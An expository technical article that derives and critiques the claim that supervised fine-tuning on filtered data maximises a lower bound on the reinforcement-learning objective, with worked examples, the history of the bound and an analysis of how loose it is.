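# Supervised fine-tuning as a lower bound on reinforcement learning, and what this says about how each generalises

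## What each training method maximises

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, then train it further for particular work such as answering questions, writing code or solving mathematics problems. The two main methods for this later stage are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the developer supplies prompts with finished responses, and training makes those responses more probable. In RL, the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring responses. The model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually run SFT before RL, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes, and the literature has often treated the two as distinct techniques.

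Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argued that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective, meaning a quantity that never exceeds the one RL maximises. Experimenters have reported that SFT stops improving early and that RL carries over better to new tasks, differences one might not expect if Qin and Springenberg are right. Whether the bound is related to these reported differences depends on what each method maximises.

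### Responses and their probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the next token is a draw from that distribution. RL researchers use the word "policy" for anything that maps a situation to a distribution over actions, and a language model fits the description. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ produces response y to prompt x. This is a product with one factor per token:

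π_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y₁|x) × π_θ(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π_θ(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Such products shrink fast. If every token has probability 0.9, a response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which for the same response is about −105. The gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, is then also a sum, with one term per token. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the SFT loss in this form, as minus the sum of the log-probabilities of an expert solution's tokens.

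The logarithm doesn't affect which policy is best for a single response, because it rises whenever the probability rises, but it does affect this once training averages over many responses or prompts.

### The two objectives

SFT maximises

E_{(x,y)∼D}[log π_θ(y|x)]

where E stands for an average, here over the prompt–response pairs in a fixed dataset D. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the responses in D as samples from a reference policy, π_ref, which may be a person or another model. Roboticists know the same procedure as behaviour cloning: copy the expert, with no reward in sight.

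RL maximises the expected reward

J(θ) = E_x E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)}[r(x,y)]

where r(x,y) is the reward for response y. The responses here are rollouts, complete samples from the model itself, so a change in θ changes which responses enter the average. In SFT the responses stay put and only their probabilities move.

For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a response is correct, for instance by comparing its final answer with a known one. Let r be 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. The expected reward on a prompt is then 1 × p(x) + 0 × (1 − p(x)) = p(x), where the pass rate p(x) is the total probability that the model assigns to correct responses. So J is the average pass rate, which is the model's average accuracy when it gets one try per problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) identifies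 J with pass@1, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a pass rate of 0.1 on a problem has a pass@16 of about 0.81.

Two models with the same average pass rate, J, can differ in their average log pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops this contrast at length. For example, a model that solves one prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has J = 0.5, as does a model that solves each half the time. The average of log p(x) is −1.20 for the first model and −0.69 for the second. The logarithm gives more weight to prompts the model rarely solves, so a small gain in pass rate at 0.1 counts nine times as much as the same gain at 0.9.

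However a model was trained, its users mostly care about J, the RL objective. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports that the usual test in its field is J on held-out prompts. SFT therefore maximises one quantity while the model is judged on another, so a bound linking the two would be useful.

### The two gradients

The SFT gradient takes one line. The data do not depend on θ, so the derivative passes straight inside the average:

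∇ E_D[log π_θ(y|x)] = E_D[∇ log π_θ(y|x)]

For RL, fix a prompt and write its share of J as a sum over all possible responses, Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x,y). Differentiating gives Σ_y r(x,y) ∇π_θ(y|x). No computer can run through every possible response, and the sum is not yet an average over samples, so sampling cannot estimate it either. The way out is the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which puts the factor π_θ(y|x) back:

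∇J = E_x E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)}[r(x,y) ∇ log π_θ(y|x)]

Sampling some responses and averaging the bracket over them gives REINFORCE, an estimator that Williams published in 1992. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the algorithms now in use from REINFORCE.

The SFT and REINFORCE gradients are both averages of ∇ log π_θ(y|x). SFT averages it over supplied responses, each with weight one, while REINFORCE averages it over responses the model has just sampled, each weighted by its reward. Training on samples from the current model is on-policy, and training on responses from any other source is off-policy. The choice of objective does not determine the source of the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) classes ordinary SFT as the case in which all rewards are +1 and the data are fixed, but it also lists methods that apply the SFT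 loss to the model's own filtered output.

One can also write the SFT gradient as though it were on-policy. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this by imagining that the model samples responses and earns a reward only for an exact copy of the supplied response y*, with the reward set to 1/π_θ(y*|x) instead of 1. Nobody could train this way, since an exact copy of a 500-token response might appear once in 10²³ samples, but this form shows two differences from RL with a verifier. SFT rewards one response rather than all correct ones, and the reward is larger when the model gives that response a low probability, because differentiating the logarithm divides by that probability.

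In practice, RL's gradient estimates are noisy, and subtracting a good baseline from the reward reduces the noise. Shen and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward on the prompt, leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇ log π_θ over the model's own samples is zero. A good baseline also gives wrong responses a negative weight, so training directly lowers their probability.

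Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many experiments comparing RL with SFT use, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the responses are all right or all wrong, the prompt contributes no gradient from the reward, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, dividing by the standard deviation weights each prompt by 1/√(p(1−p)), so GRPO maximises a slightly different objective from J.

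### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, of which A and B are correct. Real problems often have more than one correct answer, since several lines of working can lead to the same result. The model starts with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, so its pass rate is 0.50. The SFT dataset contains only answer A for this prompt.

The model computes its probabilities from scores, or logits, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of log π(A) is then 1 − π(A) for A's own score and −π(x) for the score of any other answer x, a special case of a lemma in Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Log Likelihood*. Here the gradient is +0.80 for A, −0.30 for B, −0.40 for C and −0.10 for D. B's score falls three times as fast as D's, even though B is correct and D is wrong, because the size of the gradient depends only on how probable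 the answer already is.

For RL the expected gradient on each score is π × (r − p). This gives +0.10 for A, +0.15 for B, −0.20 for C and −0.05 for D, and both correct answers rise. One step of size one along each gradient has these results:

| | A (correct, in the data) | B (correct, not in the data) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
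| After one SFT step | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| After one RL step | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

SFT's larger gain in pass rate means little, because the two gradients have different scales and the step size is arbitrary. The important results are in column B.

B's score falls because the dataset leaves out B, not because SFT maximises a logarithm. Maximising π(A) instead of log π(A) shrinks the gradient to a fifth but keeps its direction, so B's score still falls. If the dataset contains A and B in equal numbers, their scores rise by 0.30 and 0.20, even with the logarithm. A single RL update can also lower the score of a correct answer. If the model samples B and there is no baseline, REINFORCE makes the same update that SFT would make on B, and A's score drops. The scores of both correct answers rise together only on average, over samples of A and B.

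Answers A and B are both correct, so RL's objective J is 1 for a policy that always answers A, for one that always answers B, and for any mixture of the two. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove more generally, in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, that every policy that places all its probability on correct responses maximises J. By contrast, the objective for SFT on A is 0 for the policy that always answers A, −0.69 for an even mixture, and minus infinity for the policy that always answers B.

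Training can favour one correct output over another even when the objective scores them equally. In the RL step above, B gained more than A because it started with a higher probability. Lochab and colleagues show that such leads compound under GRPO. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, the probability ended up concentrated on the one that was most likely at the start. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar result for training that penalises distance from the starting model.

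The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. The order of the two matters. Let π⁺ be the starting model's success-conditioned distribution, that is, its distribution over responses given that the response is correct: 0.40 for A, 0.60 for B and nothing for C and D. Then KL(π⁺‖π) is 0.69 nats, which is −log of the pass rate. KL(π‖π⁺) is infinite, because π gives some probability to answers that π⁺ rules out.

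Many RL recipes subtract a penalty, β KL(π_θ‖π₀), from the expected reward, where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the penalty's strength. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proves that this penalty breaks the tie between perfectly accurate policies by favouring the one closest to the starting model, which is the success-conditioned distribution. In the example, that distribution is 0.69 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.20 for always answering B and 1.61 for always answering A. As β approaches zero, the ideal optimum approaches the success-conditioned distribution. Dymetman doubts that real training gets there, because a network that cannot represent the distribution exactly may score better on the penalised objective by concentrating its probability on a few correct answers.

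SFT also involves a KL divergence, but in the opposite order. Maximising E_D[log π_θ(y|x)] is equivalent, up to a constant that depends only on the data, to minimising the divergence from the data distribution to the model. This divergence becomes large if the model gives very little probability to any response in the data, and giving probability to a correct response that is missing from the data does nothing to reduce it.

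### Three separate questions

Discussions of SFT and RL tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether one objective bounds the other, which is a matter of algebra. The answer depends on the reward, how the data were generated and the conditions of the proof. At each setting of the parameters, the bound either holds or fails, whether or not anyone trains a model.

Whether SFT stops improving sooner depends on things a bound does not fix, such as the amount and variety of data, the number of passes over it, and the model's starting ability. In the four-answer example, SFT on A alone brings the pass rate to 1 if training continues, so the objective does not limit the pass rate there.

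The slogan that SFT memorises while RL generalises means that RL carries over better to new tasks, where neither method has trained on the prompts. Wu and colleagues connect this to the algebra, and name the factor 1/π_θ as a key contributor to SFT's weaker generalisation. They may be right, but the form of a gradient on the training data cannot establish it. Suppose answers A and B both earn full reward on the training prompt, but only B works in some new setting. A model that SFT has taught to answer only A fails there every time, and a model that RL has settled on B succeeds every time. But RL might equally have settled on A, and it would then fail just as badly, even though J on the training prompt is 1 in all of these cases.

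## The proof that supervised fine-tuning maximises a lower bound

The proof rests on one fact about the natural logarithm. For every positive number u,

u ≥ 1 + log u

with equality only at u = 1. The difference u − 1 − log u has slope 1 − 1/u, which is negative below u = 1 and positive above it. So the difference is smallest at u = 1, where it is zero. On a graph, the straight line u − 1 touches the curve log u at that one point and lies above it everywhere else, so "tangent bound" is a convenient name for any bound built this way.

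### One reference answer

Suppose each prompt has a single reference answer y*, and the reward is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for anything else. The pass rate on the prompt is then π_θ(y*|x), and substituting it for u gives

π_θ(y*|x) ≥ 1 + log π_θ(y*|x)

The left side is the RL objective for this prompt, and the right side is the SFT objective plus one. Averaging over prompts gives J ≥ 1 − L, where L is the SFT loss.

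| Probability of y* | Its logarithm | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.895 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| 0.1 | −2.303 | −1.303 |

The bound is negative when the probability is below 1/e, about 0.37. It is still true but useless, because a probability cannot be negative. L is the total loss for a whole response, not the average per token that training software usually reports, so for long responses the bound is nearly always far below zero.

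A verifier may accept answers other than y*. This can only raise the pass rate, so 1 + log π_θ(y*|x) remains a lower bound on accuracy as long as the verifier accepts y*.

The bound can be made exact at a probability other than 1. For any positive number q, substituting π/q for u and multiplying by q gives π ≥ q(1 + log(π/q)), which is exact at π = q. *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers* (Le Roux, 2016) uses q = 1/K for a classifier choosing among K classes, which makes the bound exact when the classifier guesses uniformly. With ten classes and a probability of 0.1 on the right class, this bound is 0.1 instead of −1.303. At a probability of 0.9, it is only 0.32, while the original bound is 0.895. The two bounds differ only in the constant that multiplies log π and the constant added to it.

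### Data from a reference policy

Real SFT data usually come from some reference policy π_ref, followed by a filter. J is an average over the model's own responses, so the first task is to rewrite it as an average over the reference policy's responses. Multiplying and dividing by π_ref does this:

J(θ) = E_ref[(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) × r(x,y)]

where E_ref averages over prompts and over responses drawn from π_ref. The ratio is an importance weight. If the model is twice as likely as the reference policy to write some response, that response counts double. Now substitute the importance weight for u:

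J(θ) ≥ E_ref[r × (1 + log π_θ − log π_ref)]

= E_ref[r log π_θ] + E_ref[r] − E_ref[r log π_ref]

Only the first term depends on θ. If the reward is 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, rejected responses contribute nothing to this term, which becomes J_ref × E_{D⁺}[log π_θ], where D⁺ is the filtered data and J_ref is the share of the reference policy's responses that pass. This is the SFT objective times a positive constant, so the parameters that maximise the SFT objective also maximise this lower bound on J.

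Qin and Springenberg write the last two terms as "cst", for constant, and drop them in the binary case. Written out, the constant is

C = E_ref[r × (1 − log π_ref)]

For text, the inequality is still true without C. The probability of a response is at most 1, so log π_ref is never positive and C is never negative, and subtracting a non-negative amount from a lower bound leaves a lower bound. But the shortened inequality is uninformative. Its right side, J_ref × E_{D⁺}[log π_θ], is never positive, and J is never negative, so it holds for any policy and any data. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives the proposition in the same shortened form. The full, informative version is in an appendix to Qin and Springenberg's paper.

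For continuous actions, the shortened inequality can be false. Suppose a reference policy picks a number uniformly from an interval of width 0.01, and every number in the interval earns a reward of 1. The probability density is 100, and its logarithm is 4.6. For a model identical to the reference policy, J is 1, so the shortened inequality becomes 1 ≥ 4.6. Restoring C, which here is 1 − 4.6, gives 1 ≥ 1. This matters a little for Qin and Springenberg, who also train simulated robots, but dropping C doesn't affect training in either setting because a constant has no gradient.

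We can apply the full bound to the four-answer example, using the starting model as the reference policy and keeping every sample of A or B, the two correct answers. The constant is then 1.18.

| Policy's probabilities for A and B | J | SFT term, E_ref[r log π_θ] | Full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.30 (same as the reference) | 0.50 | −0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.39 | 0.79 |
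| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.20 | −1.15 | 0.03 |

In practice one can rarely compute the last column, although a developer can still maximise the bound without knowing its value. C depends on the probabilities that the reference policy gave to its own responses, and nobody has these for a human writer. Qin and Springenberg lacked them too, because their reasoning data came from Gemini Flash, a Google model whose weights they could not access.

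### Conditions on the reward and the data

The reward must be non-negative because the proof multiplies both sides of u ≥ 1 + log u by it, and a negative number would reverse the inequality. Qin and Springenberg assume strictly positive rewards, but the proof also works when the reward is zero, so it covers binary rewards of 0 or 1.

Le Roux (2016) analysed negative rewards in *Efficient iterative policy optimization*. Adding a constant β to every reward can make them all non-negative without changing the best policy. But this also adds −β KL(π_ref‖π_θ) to the bound, which penalises any movement away from the reference policy. A single rollout with a very negative reward requires a large β, which slows learning from all the others. Discarding that rollout would avoid the penalty, but the objective would no longer be guaranteed to be a lower bound.

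The same condition rules out baselines, which make the rewards of wrong responses negative. Le Roux handled negative rewards with a second inequality, an upper bound on the probability of a rollout with a negative reward. It requires log π to be a concave function of the parameters, which holds for simple linear policies but not for neural networks in general. He tested the two bounds together on Cartpole, a standard task in which a cart must balance a pole, allowing 250 rollouts per run. Subtracting nearly all of the variance-minimising baseline worked best, while subtracting a quarter or half of it led to stagnation. He suggested this might be because the upper bound is of poorer quality than the lower one.

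The theorem also requires the filter and the reward to be the same. Filtering for neat formatting gives a bound on the probability of neat formatting, but not on accuracy. Qin and Springenberg's language-model experiment used 1,000 reasoning traces that other researchers had selected from about 59,000 candidates for quality and diversity. Whether a trace adds diversity depends on which other traces are already in the set, so no reward r(x,y) for a single response can reproduce that filter exactly.

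The inequality concerns the average over π_ref, but training uses only the average over a finite dataset. A large model can memorise 1,000 responses and push their average log-probability close to zero, while its log-probabilities for responses to new prompts from the same source may be no higher than before. The bound at the new parameters would then be low, even though the training loss makes it look high.

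Qin and Springenberg make one more assumption, that π_ref gives some probability to every response that the model might produce. Taken literally this would often fail. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every string of tokens, whereas a reference policy that samples only from the likeliest tokens rules most strings out. Fortunately the bound survives. Split J into the reward from responses that π_ref can produce and the reward from those it can't. The proof goes through for the first part, and the second part is never negative, so J is at least as large as before:

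J(θ) ≥ E_ref[(π_θ/π_ref) × r] ≥ E_ref[r × (1 + log(π_θ/π_ref))]

If the reference policy's support omits some responses the model can give, the rewriting step becomes an inequality in the same direction as the rest of the proof, so the result is still a lower bound, but a looser one. If the reference policy only ever answers A, the bound on the starting model in the four-answer example is 1 + log 0.20, or −0.61, while the true J is 0.50. For a model that always answers B, J is 1 and the bound is minus infinity. The argument fails with negative rewards, because the responses missing from the data could then lower J.

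### Where the bound touches J

The bound is most useful at the point where the model and the reference policy are identical. Le Roux proved that the two functions have the same value and the same gradient there. For the value, set π_θ = π_ref. The logarithm of the ratio is zero, and the bound reduces to E_ref[r], which is J. For the gradient, take a single response. Its contribution to J is proportional to π_θ, and its contribution to the bound is proportional to π_ref(1 + log(π_θ/π_ref)), whose gradient is

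(π_ref/π_θ) × ∇π_θ

When the two policies agree, the ratio is 1 and the expression reduces to ∇π_θ, the gradient of the response's contribution to J. The same result follows geometrically. If one smooth curve is never above another and meets it at a point, the two must have the same slope there, because otherwise they would cross.

The gradient of the bound is E_ref[r ∇ log π_θ]. When π_ref is the current model, this is the REINFORCE formula for ∇J. So if a developer samples responses from a model, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them, the first step is a policy-gradient step. In the four-answer example, the filtered data contain A 40% of the time and B 60%. The SFT gradient on each score is the answer's frequency in the data minus its probability under the model, which gives +0.20, +0.30, −0.40 and −0.10. These values are twice those of the RL gradient, because SFT averages over only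 the correct half of the samples.

With many prompts, this agreement depends on keeping every correct sample, so that the data contains more examples of the prompts the model solves more often. If a developer keeps only one correct response per prompt, every prompt gets equal weight. The first SFT step then follows the gradient of the average log pass rate, which gives hard prompts more weight than J does.

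After the first step, the two gradients differ. The factor π_ref/π_θ is below 1 for any response that has become more probable since sampling, so making it even more probable raises the bound less than it raises J. If the data came from a person or a different model, the gradients may differ from the start. This was the case in Qin and Springenberg's reasoning experiment, which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces from Gemini.

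When the bound does touch J at the starting model, any new policy that raises the bound must also raise J:

J(new) ≥ bound(new) > bound(start) = J(start)

Qin and Springenberg's toy problem illustrates this. A player chooses between two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the right one always gives 1. A reference policy that picks at random gets an average reward of 0.75. Its successful pulls are one-third left and two-thirds right, and SFT on them produces a policy with those proportions. The bound rises from 0.75 to 0.79 and the average reward rises to 0.83, though always pulling the right lever would give 1.

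### The bound on log J and its history

Earlier work bounded the logarithm of J instead of J itself. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton described in 1989. The rule is not based on gradient ascent and can change the parameters by large amounts in one update, but they identified circumstances in which it is certain to increase the average reward. They proved this by mapping the rule onto expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between constructing a lower bound and maximising it.

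The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, which for the logarithm means that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. With a binary reward, J is J_ref times the average importance weight over the filtered data, or more if some correct responses are missing from π_ref. Taking logs gives

log J(θ) ≥ log J_ref + E_{D⁺}[log(π_θ/π_ref)]

If m is the last average, the Jensen bound is J ≥ J_ref × e^m and the tangent bound is J ≥ J_ref × (1 + m). Since e^m is never less than 1 + m, the Jensen bound is always at least as tight, and it is never negative. For the policy that gives A and B a probability of 0.10 each, J is 0.20, the Jensen bound is 0.196 and the tangent bound is 0.03. For the policy with 0.30 and 0.60, J is 0.90 and the bounds are 0.89 and 0.79.

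Yet θ enters both bounds only through E_{D⁺}[log π_θ], so the same policy maximises both, and SFT on filtered data is the way to find it. In practice, the tangent bound is easier to modify because it holds for each response separately. It also matches the gradient of J where it touches J, whereas the Jensen bound matches the gradient of log J.

Jensen's inequality applies across prompts too. The exponential of the average log pass rate is the geometric mean of the pass rates, which is never larger than their arithmetic mean, J. With pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is √0.09 = 0.3 and J is 0.5. When each prompt has one reference answer and the reward is for an exact copy, the geometric mean equals e^(−L), where L is the SFT loss, so e^(−L) is a lower bound on J. The tangent bound, 1 − L, is −0.20 for the same two prompts. A single prompt with a pass rate near zero pulls the geometric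 mean towards zero, however well the model does on the others, but it lowers J by at most its share of the prompts.

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, turned Dayan and Hinton's framework into a method for robot arms. The task was to learn which motor commands produce a desired movement of the hand. If the policy samples commands from a normal distribution, maximising the reward-weighted log-probability amounts to fitting a regression that predicts commands from situations and gives more weight to better-rewarded commands, which is why the method is called reward-weighted regression. Replacing the graded rewards with weights of 1 and 0, and the motor commands with text, turns the method into SFT on filtered data.

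Their rewards were negative costs with no lower limit, so they applied a transformation to make them positive. Adjusting the transformation during learning made convergence four times faster in a one-dimensional example. An increasing transformation doesn't change which command is best in each situation, but it can change the ranking of policies that choose at random, because the average of the transformed rewards generally differs from the transformed average reward. In simulation, a three-joint arm needed about two hours of real-time training, and a seven-joint arm needed about six.

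Peters and Schaal treated each command as a separate decision with an immediate reward. In 2008, in *Policy Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics*, Kober and Peters extended the bound to sequences of actions with a reward for the whole sequence. This setting also describes a language model writing a response token by token. Kober and Peters showed that the gradient of the bound approaches REINFORCE's as the new policy approaches the one that collected the data. They also introduced an algorithm called PoWER ("policy learning by weighting exploration with the returns") and used it to teach a real robot arm to catch a ball in a cup.

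On two simulated benchmarks, PoWER was the best of five methods and a sequence version of reward-weighted regression was the worst, although both come from the same bound. In PoWER, the robot's random exploration depends on its state, whereas the other method adds independent noise at every step. Kober and Peters (2010), in *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics*, a longer journal version, give three reasons why independent noise performs badly: it makes the parameter updates more variable, the small disturbances tend to cancel out before they affect the movement, and the jerks can damage the robot. So two methods derived from one bound can perform very differently because they collect different data. The journal version also notes that the bound is tight only with its constant, the term that Qin and Springenberg later left out.

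Le Roux returned to the subject because of a problem at Criteo, the online advertising company where he worked. Criteo could collect about a billion samples from each version of its bidding policy but could release a new version only every few hours or days, so he wanted to improve the policy as far as possible between releases. He replaced Jensen's inequality with u ≥ 1 + log u, which let him choose the point where the bound touches J. He showed that PoWER is the special case in which that point stays at the policy that collected the data. Moving the point during training leads to importance-weighted SFT, among other methods.

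Qin and Springenberg took the last step by treating the curation of an SFT dataset as a binary reward. They acknowledge how much they borrowed, and describe the connection as known but underexplored for large models. They also cover data with quality grades. If the reward is the number of quality thresholds a response clears, and the dataset includes each response once for each threshold it clears, then SFT maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. They present this as a way to tighten the bound, but it changes the reward as well as the data. The graded and binary bounds therefore apply to different objectives, and which is tighter depends on the reward one wants to maximise.

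### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

A separate line of theory connects SFT to inverse RL, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that the token-by-token SFT objective equals the objective of an inverse-RL method called IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn fits a score Q(s,a) for writing token a after text s. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all possible next tokens, and let s′ be the text after adding a. The method maximises the average of Q(s,a) − V(s′) summed along the expert's text, minus the value of V at the prompt. A language model's log-probability for a token is Q(s,a) − V(s), so over a whole response the V terms cancel and only the sum of the log-probabilities remains. The proof needs rewards without discounting, text that grows by exactly the token chosen, and no extra penalty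 on the inferred reward. The result is an equality, unlike Qin and Springenberg's inequality, but it concerns a reward inferred from the demonstrations and does not guarantee accuracy under a verifier. Li and colleagues also ran RL on the inferred reward after SFT, scoring each token by how much its log-probability had risen since the halfway point of SFT. Across four base models and three instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained this way had win rates of 55% to 67% against the SFT models they started from.

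## How loose the bound is and whether looseness limits the result

The bound equals J when the model and the reference policy are identical, and it usually drops below J as training moves the model away from the reference. Qin and Springenberg say this weakens SFT's connection to RL, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* links the loose bound to memorisation and limited generalisation. Judging these inferences requires knowing how large the gap gets and which policy maximises the bound, both of which can be determined exactly for a right-or-wrong reward.

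### The size of the gap

Take a single prompt, and let c be the reference policy's pass rate on it. Only correct responses contribute to the bound. The reference policy gives a correct response the probability π_ref = c × π_ref⁺, where π_ref⁺ is its success-conditioned distribution. So the bound is

c × E_{π_ref⁺}[1 + log(π_θ/π_ref)]

= c × E_{π_ref⁺}[1 + log(1/c) + log(π_θ/π_ref⁺)]

= c × [1 + log(1/c) − KL(π_ref⁺‖π_θ)]

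Training can change only the KL term in the bound. If training starts from π_ref, the KL divergence is initially log(1/c), so the bound and J both equal c. With unlimited filtered data and a model that can represent π_ref⁺, SFT brings the divergence to zero. The bound then reaches its maximum, c(1 + log(1/c)), while J reaches 1 because π_ref⁺ produces only correct responses.

| Reference pass rate, c | Bound and J at the start | Bound after SFT | J after SFT |
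|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1 |

When the reference policy is right 10% of the time, the bound guarantees at most 33% accuracy for any policy, even one that is always right. The bound can guarantee 90% accuracy only if the reference policy already succeeds about 59% of the time.

The gap has two parts. Let p be the model's pass rate and π_θ⁺ its own success-conditioned distribution. Then

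J − bound = [p − c − c log(p/c)] + c × KL(π_ref⁺‖π_θ⁺)

The bracket grows as the model's pass rate moves away from the reference policy's. The last term grows as the model's mix of correct responses moves away from the reference policy's, even if the pass rate stays the same. A low bound can therefore mean that the model is often wrong, or that its mix of correct responses differs from the reference policy's, as with the model that always answers B in the four-answer example.

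### Why looseness alone sets no limit

J is 1 in every row of the table's last column, however low the bound is. This requires a verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same response, a reference policy that sometimes succeeds on the prompt, and a model that can represent π_ref⁺. The policy that maximises the bound then also maximises J. Training uses the bound to choose a policy, and the bound's maximum value doesn't matter for this purpose.

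The second condition matters in practice. If the reference policy never solves a prompt, c is zero, the bound is zero for every model, and the filtered data contain no examples for that prompt. SFT on other prompts might still improve the model on this one, but the inequality does not guarantee it.

The Jensen bound from the previous section makes the same point in another way. Substituting c and π_ref⁺ into it gives

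J ≥ e^{−KL(π_ref⁺‖π_θ)}

After ideal SFT the divergence is zero and the Jensen bound is 1, which equals the true accuracy for any c above zero. The same training maximises both bounds on a prompt, so the tangent bound's 33% comes from the choice of inequality in the proof. The Jensen bound also stays high when the model falls slightly short of π_ref⁺. At a divergence of 0.1 nats it guarantees an accuracy of at least 90%, while the tangent bound with c = 0.1 guarantees 32%.

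Comparisons of tightness are especially unreliable when they omit the constant, because the inequality then means only that a non-negative J exceeds a non-positive number. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* omits the constant when it compares SFT with Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a variant that multiplies each response's gradient by the probability the model gives that response. By its theorem, DFT's bound is strictly tighter whenever the model gives the demonstrations unequal probabilities. This holds at the start of the four-answer example, where the bounds without the constant are −0.68 for SFT and −0.66 for DFT. But with the constant, SFT's bound there is 0.50, which equals J, so no lower bound can be tighter.

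The paper also uses final accuracy as a proxy for tightness. On three medical benchmarks, SFT averaged 33.4%, the paper's own method 42.0% and an RL algorithm called DAPO 42.3%, and the paper cites this ordering as support for its theory. But DFT scored 26.0%, so by the same proxy its bound would be looser than SFT's, contrary to the theorem. The paper attributes DFT's result to the model drifting too far from its starting point, which may well be right. However, accuracy is an estimate of J, and tightness is the gap between J and the bound, so accuracy alone can't measure it.

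### Long responses

Both bounds become much looser as responses get longer. A model that gives each token of a 500-token response a probability of 0.99 gives the whole response a probability of only 0.0066. If that response is the single reference answer, the tangent bound is 1 + log 0.0066, or about −4. Yet the model may be highly accurate, because much of the remaining 99.3% of the probability could be on responses that give the same solution in different words.

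The KL divergence adds up over tokens in the same way. If the model differs from π_ref⁺ by an average of 0.01 nats per token, which is small by the standards of language modelling, the divergence over 500 tokens is 5 nats. With c = 0.5, the tangent bound is then −1.65 and the Jensen bound is 0.0067, so the model's accuracy could be anything from 0.7% to 100%. The bounds are weaker still for reasoning traces of several thousand tokens.

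### When maximising the bound does cost reward

In Qin and Springenberg's two-lever game, where the left lever gives a reward half the time, SFT on the successful pulls scored 5/6 out of a possible 1. More data of the same kind would not remove this shortfall.

The reason is that the reward depends partly on luck. Let R(a) be the success rate of action a. Filtering leaves each action with a frequency proportional to π_ref(a) × R(a), so a policy that imitates the filtered data earns

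E_ref[R²] / E_ref[R]

If every R is 0 or 1, as with a deterministic verifier, then R² = R and the policy earns 1. With success rates of 0.5 and 1, it earns 0.625/0.75, or 5/6. Qin and Springenberg attribute the problem to SFT being unable to use information from failures. The filter discards the failures, which would show that the left lever is unreliable. With a deterministic verifier, discarding them does no harm on a prompt the reference policy sometimes solves, because a response that succeeds once always succeeds.

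In the lever game, J and the bound rank policies differently. A policy that pulls the right lever 90% of the time earns 0.95 and has a bound of 0.64. The policy that SFT produces earns less but has a higher bound of 0.79.

Repeating the procedure closes the gap. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, derive the reward after k rounds of sampling, filtering and imitating, assuming that each round reproduces the successful distribution exactly:

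E_ref[R^{k+1}] / E_ref[R^k]

For the two levers, this gives 0.75 at the start, then 0.833, 0.9, 0.944 and 0.971, as the share of left pulls falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17. Brun and Sun prove that, for a broad class of decision problems, the process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. If the starting policy never pulls the right lever, filtering cannot introduce it.

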